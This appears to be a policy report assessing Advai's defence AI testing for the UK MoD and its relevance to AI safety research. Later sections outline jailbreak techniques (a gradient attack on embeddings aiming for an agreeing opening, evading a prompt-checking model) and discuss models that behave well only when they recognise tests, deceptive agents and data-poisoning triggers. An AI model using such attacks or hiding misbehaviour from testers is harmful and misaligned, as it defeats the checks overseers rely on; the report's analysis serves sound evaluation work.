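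Cole and Wilkinson cite an American strike that hit a school during the war in Iran. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly using out-of-date data, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. If these reports are right, human review can fail when the stakes are very high. The case is weaker support for Nelson's wider argument, because a perfectly robust model would also choose the wrong target if its data were out of date.

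Adversarial patterns usually don't fool people, an advantage that Nelson underrates. People and detectors therefore make partly different mistakes, so using both can be much better than using either alone. This helps only if the reviewer sees the picture, has time to look at it, and is free to disagree with the detector.

Testers can measure all of this by giving operators a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures, at the speed expected in use, and scoring the person and detector together. JSP 936 requires teams to involve users in testing, including after retraining (paragraph 122), and recommends additional expert checks on outputs that support risky decisions (paragraph 180). A test of the detector alone can't show whether those checks work.

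The ministry also relies on individual office staff to verify AI-generated information, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), which reports the result of a freedom of information request. Errors in a policy paper are usually less urgent than errors in targeting. But if nobody records where staff used AI, it will be hard to find out how often their checks fail.

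### How independent is Advai?

Advai helps customers design the Arena's tests and supplies the platform that runs them. It is also one of the five companies contracted to give DAIC technical support, but the public description of its role is too vague to show whether it advises on choosing models. There is no public evidence that Advai has favoured any supplier.

Advai's customer in the Arena is the ministry, so Advai is more independent of the company that made the model than a tester paid by that company would be. It is less independent of DAIC, which exists to promote AI in defence and wants the Arena to succeed. Advai is not independent of its own tests at all, so if it overlooked a type of attack when it designed them, it will probably overlook the same attack when it interprets the results.

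Advai also sells testing and advice on repairs. If it helped a supplier improve a detector and then scored that detector in the Arena, it would be judging its own work and might know more about that model than about competing models. There is no public evidence that this has happened. To prevent it, Advai should declare any paid work for an entrant, and somebody else should test that entrant's model.

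The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a partner in the Arena, invests in companies, but its partnership doesn't show that it owns part of Advai. Endole counts four shareholders in its summary of Advai's filings. The full filings at Companies House should help to settle whether the fund is one of them, although a fund can hold shares through another body. Owning shares in Advai would give the fund a reason to want the platform to succeed, but no obvious reason to prefer one detector to another. Shares in a company that entered a model would matter more, and the ministry could publish a list of any such holdings.

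JSP 936 has no paragraph on a tester's commercial interests. The Procurement Act 2023, however, requires public buyers to take reasonable steps to identify conflicts of interest among people who influence a purchase, including outside advisers, and to prevent those conflicts from giving any supplier an unfair advantage. Buyers must also prepare a conflicts assessment before inviting tenders. These rules are designed to protect rival bidders, and following them doesn't show whether the tester is competent.

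An honest tester with no conflict of interest can still miss a serious weakness, and a tester's competence is hard to establish. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with people involved in certifying AI for machinery. They said that different auditors should reach the same verdict on the same evidence, but that it is hard to find objective criteria that would make them do so.

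The ministry could test Advai by planting faulty models. Dstl could build a weakness into each of ten detectors, such as a defence that only obscures the gradients an attacker uses, and enter them in the Arena under invented names. If Advai found all ten weaknesses, the formula used for retraining would give 95 per cent confidence that it finds at least 74 per cent of weaknesses of that kind. If it found only six, the ministry would know to improve the tests. This check would cost little and be better evidence than any statement about independence.

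### The defence assurance market

Few outsiders can check a company like Advai, partly because the market for its services is young. Karner, Knack and colleagues studied that market in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026), written for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. Between August and October 2025, they reviewed public documents and held 15 interviews with government representatives and companies.

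The study found large differences between organisations. One intelligence organisation does most of its assurance itself and uses outside tools only for specialist tests. Police forces commissioned outside tests of live facial recognition. Interviewees described defence as having "pockets of excellence" in assessing technology generally, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". Several thought outside companies were essential because the ministry lacks the skills and resources to do all the work. They also wanted independent tests because a supplier assessing its own product is not impartial.

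Testers often can't see the training data or learn how the customer will use the system. Buyers can't easily tell a good tester from a bad one, because there is no established certification. Interviewees said JSP 936 had been useful for orienting discussions but needed more detail. Karner and colleagues suggest that the Arena could help pick out the best models, but that it is a difficult way to test AI built into larger platforms.

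Their recommendations include certification for assurance companies, clearer lists of the evidence that suppliers must provide, training for senior decision-makers, and multi-year partnerships. They also suggest commissioning independent research on the assurance services themselves, including feedback from customers. This research deserves the most attention because it is the only recommendation that would directly show whether the testing works.

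Fifteen interviews are a small sample, and some of the interviewees sell assurance. Imperial College London's Centre for Sectoral Economic Performance supported the study, which aimed to help the market grow. The study is good evidence of what insiders find difficult. It doesn't measure how often outside testers find faults that in-house teams miss, so it can't show that buying more assurance would make military AI safer.

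One interviewee described an arrangement that would suit defence well. The government would set the criteria and thresholds, outside companies would test against them, and the government would validate the results. The ministry would keep control of the standard and wouldn't have to take a tester's results on trust. But it would need enough skilled staff to do the validation, and a shortage of such staff is one of the main reasons to hire outsiders.

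The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sets out the government's wider plan in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). DSIT counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, of which specialist outside testers are a relatively small part. It values the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and predicts more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down, which is far from certain. These figures cover the whole economy, not just defence.

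Burges Salmon summarises the roadmap's main challenges, which include uncertain quality, a shortage of qualified people and limited access to information. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which checks the organisations that issue certificates, has not accredited any existing AI assurance certifications. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* adds that suppliers may be reluctant to tell a government customer everything about their systems.

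DSIT's answers include a professional certification scheme, a list of the skills that assurers need, and an £11 million innovation fund. By mid-2026 it had formed a consortium. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on certification, the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement and innovation, and techUK represents industry. The roadmap dates from the previous government, so its future is less certain than its published aims suggest. Certification would also mainly show that a tester had the right training, whereas giving the tester a model with a deliberately planted fault would show whether they could find it.

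### Secrecy and reliance on contractors

Even a competent tester with no conflicts of interest can't reassure the public if nobody outside the ministry sees the results. In October 2026, the charity Action on Armed Violence made a broader criticism in *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), which argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control of military AI. *Did arms firms help shape MoD spending rules* (Overton, 2026), published the same day, uses government documents to argue that large defence companies influenced the ministry's procurement rules.

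The ministry maintains that it already acts responsibly, based on JSP 936, which Pollard described as the main framework for adopting AI safely. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* covers the government's reply to a parliamentary committee that had urged caution. The government said the committee's advice already matched its approach, that it would always comply with the law, and that its priority was to maximise military capability against adversaries who were unlikely to be as responsible. The reply predates Overton's articles, so it doesn't address them directly.

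Secrecy about attacks is easy to justify, since a list of patterns that defeat British drones would help an enemy, but secrecy about the process is harder to justify. JSP 936 calls for as much transparency as security allows (paragraph 95), and Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and transparency about how the armed forces introduce AI. The ministry can't expect outsiders to trust that the directive is being followed when it allows exceptions and nobody outside knows how many there are.

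Hiring an outside tester partly addresses the worry about contractors. The ministry then relies less on a supplier's claims about its model, but more on the tester. One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees thought an assurance process entirely "outside of Crown control" would not be trustworthy. The ministry therefore needs some staff who can repeat a test and challenge the result, even if contractors do most of the work.

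Parliament could get a useful check without seeing technical secrets if the ministry published how many AI systems it had in use, how many had been tested by someone other than their developer, how many had changed since that test, and how many it had withdrawn. An enemy would learn almost nothing from these numbers. The ministry could take them from the annual statements of AI ethical assurance that each branch of the armed forces must already send to the Second Permanent Secretary, backed by evidence that an auditor can examine (paragraph 99).

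## Whether the defence work contributes to AI safety research

AI safety research is work on keeping capable AI systems from causing serious harm. A capable system here is something like a large language model that can write software or carry out a long task, rather than a detector that locates vans in images. The harm may come from a person who persuades a model to explain how to make a weapon, or from the model itself, if training has given it aims that its developers did not intend.

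DASA uses "AI safety" more loosely. Its case study calls Advai a leader in "military and commercial AI safety", which could cover almost any work that makes AI more dependable. Advai contributes in that sense, since a detector that mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher could get people killed. It is harder to say whether the work helps people who study more capable systems. It might help through its methods, its publications, the people and institutions involved, or the problems it studies.

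### From altered pictures to altered prompts

DASA says Advai's early work provided insights that "transferred directly" to the security of language models, but it gives no example. Its first projects with Advai covered text as well as images, so some of these insights may have transferred only from older text models to newer ones.

The general idea is sound, and published research supports it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) traces the history back to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to an input could fool a neural network. For most of the next decade, researchers proposed defences that others later broke, often with attacks that already existed. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues found that existing text attacks worked poorly against well-trained chatbots, but that altered images worked on models that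 accept both text and pictures. They guessed that a better text attack would succeed, and Zou and colleagues soon produced one. Attack strings that Zou's team computed on small models also worked on the largest commercial ones, and attackers use the same kind of transfer against detectors.

The mathematics is similar too. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, its embedding. The attacker chooses a target opening for the answer, such as "Sure, here is", because a model that begins by agreeing tends to carry on. The loss is now low when the model is likely to give that opening. An attacker who has the model's files can lower the loss with repeated steps:

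eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − a · sign(hₖ),

where eₖ stands for the embeddings after k steps, hₖ for the gradient of the loss and a for the step size. This is projected gradient descent without the projection, since nothing limits the size of the change. The minus sign is there because the attacker wants a particular answer, rather than any wrong one. Schwinn and colleagues tried this on a small version of Meta's Llama 2. The model gave the agreeing response to every harmful request in a standard set, after about nine passes through the model on average.

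However, the numbers this attack produces don't correspond to any words, so nobody can type them into a chatbot. An attacker limited to words has to swap whole tokens instead of making small numerical changes, which was far slower. Other parts of the work also carry over badly. Advai's textures have to avoid human attention, but someone asking for bomb-making instructions doesn't care how strange the prompt looks. Scoring is also harder, because people agree much less often about which answers are harmful than about where a van is.

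Testing a defence with an attack designed to beat it is the practice that carries over best to AI safety research. Schwinn and colleagues tested a defence in which a second model checks every fragment of a prompt for a harmful instruction. The defence relied on the attacker including such an instruction, so the researchers replaced the suspicious words with vague ones and added a computed string of near-gibberish. The chatbot agreed to help, and the checking model flagged nothing. Advai seems to have made the same mistake of relying on an assumption about the attack when it used JPEG compression. The attack on the checking model was only one demonstration, but research from 2025 suggests that defences for language models often fail once attackers adapt to them.

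*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress was slow even on small changes to images, and that the problems with language models are harder and less clearly defined. Nicholas Carlini, one of its four authors, also co-wrote the 2018 study that broke the image defences. Expertise in attacking image models therefore reached language models through at least one well-known researcher. But he had no solution to the image problem, so the expertise that carried over was mostly in attacking models and testing them honestly.

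Those are still worth having, because resistance to attack is now a recognised part of AI safety. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* covers a survey of the evidence written for policymakers. It reports that sophisticated attackers can break a model's safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7 per cent of the time, because

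1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067.

A tester who tried each request once would find that the safeguards held 93 per cent of the time, but an attacker who tried 50 times would get through 97 per cent of the time. These figures are rough, because real attempts resemble one another. But a tester with a background in attacks is less likely to stop after one attempt.

DASA's claim is therefore believable, but there is no public sign that a technique Advai developed for defence made a language model safer or revealed a weakness that other researchers didn't already know about.

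### Three dozen posts and no papers

Advai appears to have published no research papers, though one that an employee wrote under a university's name would be easy to miss. The company mostly publishes posts in its *Journal*, which lists about three dozen from December 2020 to November 2025. Many are for managers, with titles such as "What is Robust AI". A few are more technical, including the account of the NCSC study and a 2021 post about a simple black-box attack on an image classifier. Without papers, other researchers have little to cite or build on.

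Research plans have been easier to find than results. Carruthers (2023), in *Grant to 'Determine Real World AI Trustworthiness and Robustness'*, announced public money for independent test environments for computer vision. A year later EPCC (2024), Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, announced that Advai would use its supercomputers to stress-test language models, and that this would allow "breakthrough research" into why AI systems fail. Neither project seems to have led to a public paper, although the confidentiality terms in Advai's Dstl contract wouldn't obviously apply to either.

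Publication matters more in this field than in most because many defences against adversarial attacks looked good until someone else tested them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) warns that research on language models could repeat the errors of earlier work on image models. Outsiders cannot repeat a private test, so even an excellent one does little to prevent this.

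Defence-funded research can be published. Dstl required City, University of London to publish its related research, and Norwegian, Dutch and Belgian defence researchers have published work on hiding things from AI. Safety researchers, meanwhile, also withhold some material. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, released all their test prompts but withheld the models' answers, some of which could have helped criminals. They also quote the British government's AI safety institute as saying it keeps details of its methods confidential so that developers can't game its tests.

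The institute does publish other work. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes aggregated results from two years of the institute's tests. By comparison, Advai seems to have contributed almost nothing to the research literature.

### Two weeks before the Bletchley summit

Advai came closest to mainstream AI safety in October 2023, when the Frontier AI Taskforce hired it. The Taskforce was a new government team that evaluated risks from the most advanced models. In a press release titled *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Mason-Rutherford, 2023), Advai announced that the two would explore the weaknesses of large language models and the security implications.

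IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reports that the Taskforce hired Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific at about the same time. Faculty was to find out how much a language model could help a novice do harm, and Gryphon Scientific was to study how far language models could speed up the life sciences. The article gives no task for Advai, but it says the contracts together were meant to cover AI's effect on human capabilities in specialised fields and "risks around current safeguards". The other two firms' tasks fall under the first subject, so Advai probably worked on the second. That would be AI safety research, and close to what Advai already knew how to do.

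The results are much less clear. The government announced the contract about two weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the Taskforce was to present its first findings. Advai may have started before the announcement, but it can't have had long. The second progress report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) promised demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress, but didn't credit any of them to Advai, one of 11 partners. For loss of control, the report named another partner, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in language models.

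The Taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the AI Security Institute. Sully had hoped for "an enduring relationship", but Advai's *Company News* lists no later work for the institute, though it covers news as minor as a hiring manager's award. The contract is good evidence that people who worked on AI safety thought Advai's skills were relevant, but poor evidence of a lasting contribution.

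### Damian Ruck and the MLCommons benchmark

In April 2024 Advai announced that an employee, Damian Ruck, had contributed to a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. Carruthers (2024), in *Damian Ruck contributes to new AI Safety benchmark*, says Ruck drew on his experience of Advai's projects but doesn't explain what he contributed.

The benchmark itself is safety research. Version 0.5 had 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories, designed to test whether a chatbot would give dangerous answers. Vidgen and colleagues warned that it was preliminary and that nobody should use it to assess a real system. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which has 12 categories, a five-level grade, and separate sets of practice and hidden prompts. The AI Model Arena would benefit from the same separation, which protects against overfitting.

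The first paper has 96 authors and the second has many, but Ruck isn't among them. This doesn't mean that Advai exaggerated. The working group was open to anyone, and its four weekly meetings typically drew more than 100 people, so someone could easily have given useful advice without becoming an author. But with so many participants and no description of what Ruck did, his involvement is weak evidence of what defence testing added. The most natural guess is that he helped with attacks or test design.

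The benchmark also covers only part of AI safety. Each test is one prompt and one answer. This is a fair way to check whether a chatbot will help a criminal, but it can't show what a model does over a long task or whether the model has aims of its own.

### Rumours among agents at York

The partnership with the University of York comes closer to the problem of unintended harm. It is a Knowledge Transfer Partnership, a public scheme that brings academic researchers into companies, and it funds a senior researcher for three years. The post went to Matthew Lutz, who had studied how army ants join their bodies into bridges without a leader. *Ant Inspiration in AI Safety* (Carruthers, 2024) explains that many simple AI agents might likewise do something harmful together that none of them was designed to do.

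An early experiment copied the children's game of whispering a message along a line. Between 8 and 16 agents, each running on a language model, held one-to-one discussions and changed partners every round. One agent began with the truth and the others with random guesses. If every discussion passed on the truth, the number of agents that had it could double each round, so a group of 16 would need only four rounds. Instead, several false versions soon spread.

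That may sound alarming, but some of it would happen by chance. Suppose that whenever two agents disagree, they both settle on one of their two answers, and that the truth wins a share q of the discussions it takes part in. If n agents keep talking until they all agree, and nobody guesses the truth at the start, the chance that the truth prevails is

(1 − r) / (1 − rⁿ), where r = (1 − q)/q.

If the agents can't tell a fact from a guess, q is one half and the truth's chance of prevailing is 1/n, or about 6 per cent for 16 agents. If the truth wins 60 per cent of its discussions, that chance rises to about a third, and at 75 per cent it is about two-thirds. It would therefore be useful to know what raises q. Making agents give evidence for their answers might do so. Carruthers mentions "promising mitigation strategies" but doesn't describe them, and the post has no figures.

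*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a later study by other researchers, measured a related effect in groups of agents trying to recover the facts of a story, with and without one deceptive member. The majority got the truth in 72.5 per cent of 360 runs without the deceiver and in 14.2 per cent of another 360 with it, not counting the deceiver's vote. Groups using Grok-4.5 did better than those using the other two models when every agent was honest, but worse when one was deceptive. As with the object detectors, good results under ordinary conditions were a poor guide to results under attack.

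York and Advai had therefore picked a good question early, though they weren't alone. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 paper about attacks on debates between language models. Lutz's post should last until about 2027, so the partnership may still publish a paper.

The partnership also has less adventurous aims. York was to get a review of AMLAS, its method for building a safety argument for machine learning in autonomous systems, based on Advai's commercial experience. Advai was to get an automated platform for testing AI, according to *Awarded an Innovate UK KTP scheme* (Carruthers, 2023). The money comes from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, rather than from defence. Defence contracts probably helped Advai survive long enough to take part, so the partnership is an indirect benefit of the defence work, though perhaps the most valuable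 one for AI safety.

The claim about the Alan Turing Institute is much weaker. DASA writes that Advai contributed to the institute's "framework for AI security" and influenced national policy, but it doesn't name the framework or the policy, or explain what Advai contributed. DASA may have meant the institute's work on how national security bodies should assess AI from outside suppliers. Advai could have written part of the framework or given one interview. Until someone identifies the document, the claim is weak evidence that Advai contributed to AI safety research.

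### A missed van and a model that behaves well only in tests

The AI Security Institute works on a subject far from Advai's defence work. The institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, researches safeguards, alignment (getting a model's aims to match what its developers intend) and control (preventing harm even if those aims are wrong). Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists tests of cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and influence on people. Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the institute published guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate the most advanced models.

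A model that deceives its evaluators would create an especially awkward gap between testing and use, because it might give safe answers whenever it seems to be in a test and behave differently once people rely on it. Is that the same sort of failure as a detector that misses a van with a printed sheet on its bonnet?

There is a reasonable case that the defence work contributes to AI safety research. The detector and the language model both do well on ordinary tests and badly in situations that their developers didn't try. An average score is therefore misleading, and the tester has to search for the worst case, such as a pattern that raises the detector's loss or a prompt, tool or temptation that brings out the language model's bad behaviour. Someone who has spent years watching defences that passed weak tests fail stronger ones should be suspicious of a chatbot that has never misbehaved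 in a laboratory.

The case against is that the detector isn't working against the tester. A van in a test and a van at the gate look much the same to it, so a larger test gives a better estimate of how it will perform. This breaks down if a model can recognise a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of tempting situations in real use. It recognises 95 per cent of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. The testers will see it misbehave in only

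0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per cent

of their tests. Running a hundred times as many would measure that 0.5 per cent very precisely and still be wrong about real use by a factor of 20. The testers need more realistic tests, or evidence from inside the model. Neither fog nor printed patches offer much practice at this.

The remedies also differ. Training a detector on more pictures of foggy vans usually makes it better at finding vans in fog, but training a deceptive model on the tests it failed could teach it either to behave honestly or to recognise those tests.

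Data poisoning falls in between. An attacker who tampers with the training pictures might produce a detector that finds every van except those with a certain sticker. The detector has no aims, but it passes every ordinary test and fails when the attacker wants it to. Methods for finding such a hidden trigger might also help with a language model that hides its behaviour. If Dstl wanted to fund work that helps AI safety as well as defence, data poisoning would be a sensible subject. Advai's public accounts of its defence work, however, are mostly about altered inputs.

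Defence testing is therefore fairly close to the half of AI safety that deals with people breaking a model's safeguards, but far from the half that deals with models having unintended aims. The Taskforce seems to have agreed in 2023, when it turned to Apollo Research rather than Advai for help with loss of control.

### The Financial Conduct Authority contract

Much of Advai's expertise has gone into financial services instead. *AI Live Testing Support* (2025), an official notice, confirms that the Financial Conduct Authority awarded the £280,560 contract of September 2025, which is worth almost as much as either of the two Dstl contracts. It was for Advai to provide consultants for a service that helps financial firms test AI before they use it on the market. The contract ran until June 2026, with an option to extend it to September.

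This work is useful, and some of it could become public. The regulator wants to explore evaluation methods and possible benchmarks, which others could then use. But the contract pays for advice on using AI responsibly in finance, and nothing in the notice concerns models that deceive people or help them make weapons. DASA also reports that Advai plans "greater commercialisation". In the same case study, Sully complains that most of the world's leading AI research happens in private companies "behind closed doors", a fair complaint that also applies to Advai.

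The regulator's contract is moderately good evidence that defence funding produced a consultancy that does some research, rather than a research group. Advai is small, and staff who advise banks have less time to write papers about language models. But one contract doesn't prove that Advai has given up on research. If a consultant costs £1,000 a day, the fee would pay for about 280 days, or a little more than one person's working year. Commercial income can also support researchers whom no defence customer would pay for.

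In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest how companies like Advai could become more useful to AI safety. They want the AI Security Institute to set requirements for British assurance firms and to develop Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard. They name Apollo Research and Faculty as firms in the network around the institute. They don't mention Advai, but they don't claim to give a full list.

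They also point out that the institute can't force anyone to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. A defence ministry has more leverage over its own suppliers because it can refuse to buy a model it isn't allowed to test. If Advai learned something general from that access and released it as a test for Inspect, the institute could run the same test on far more capable models than those Advai sees.
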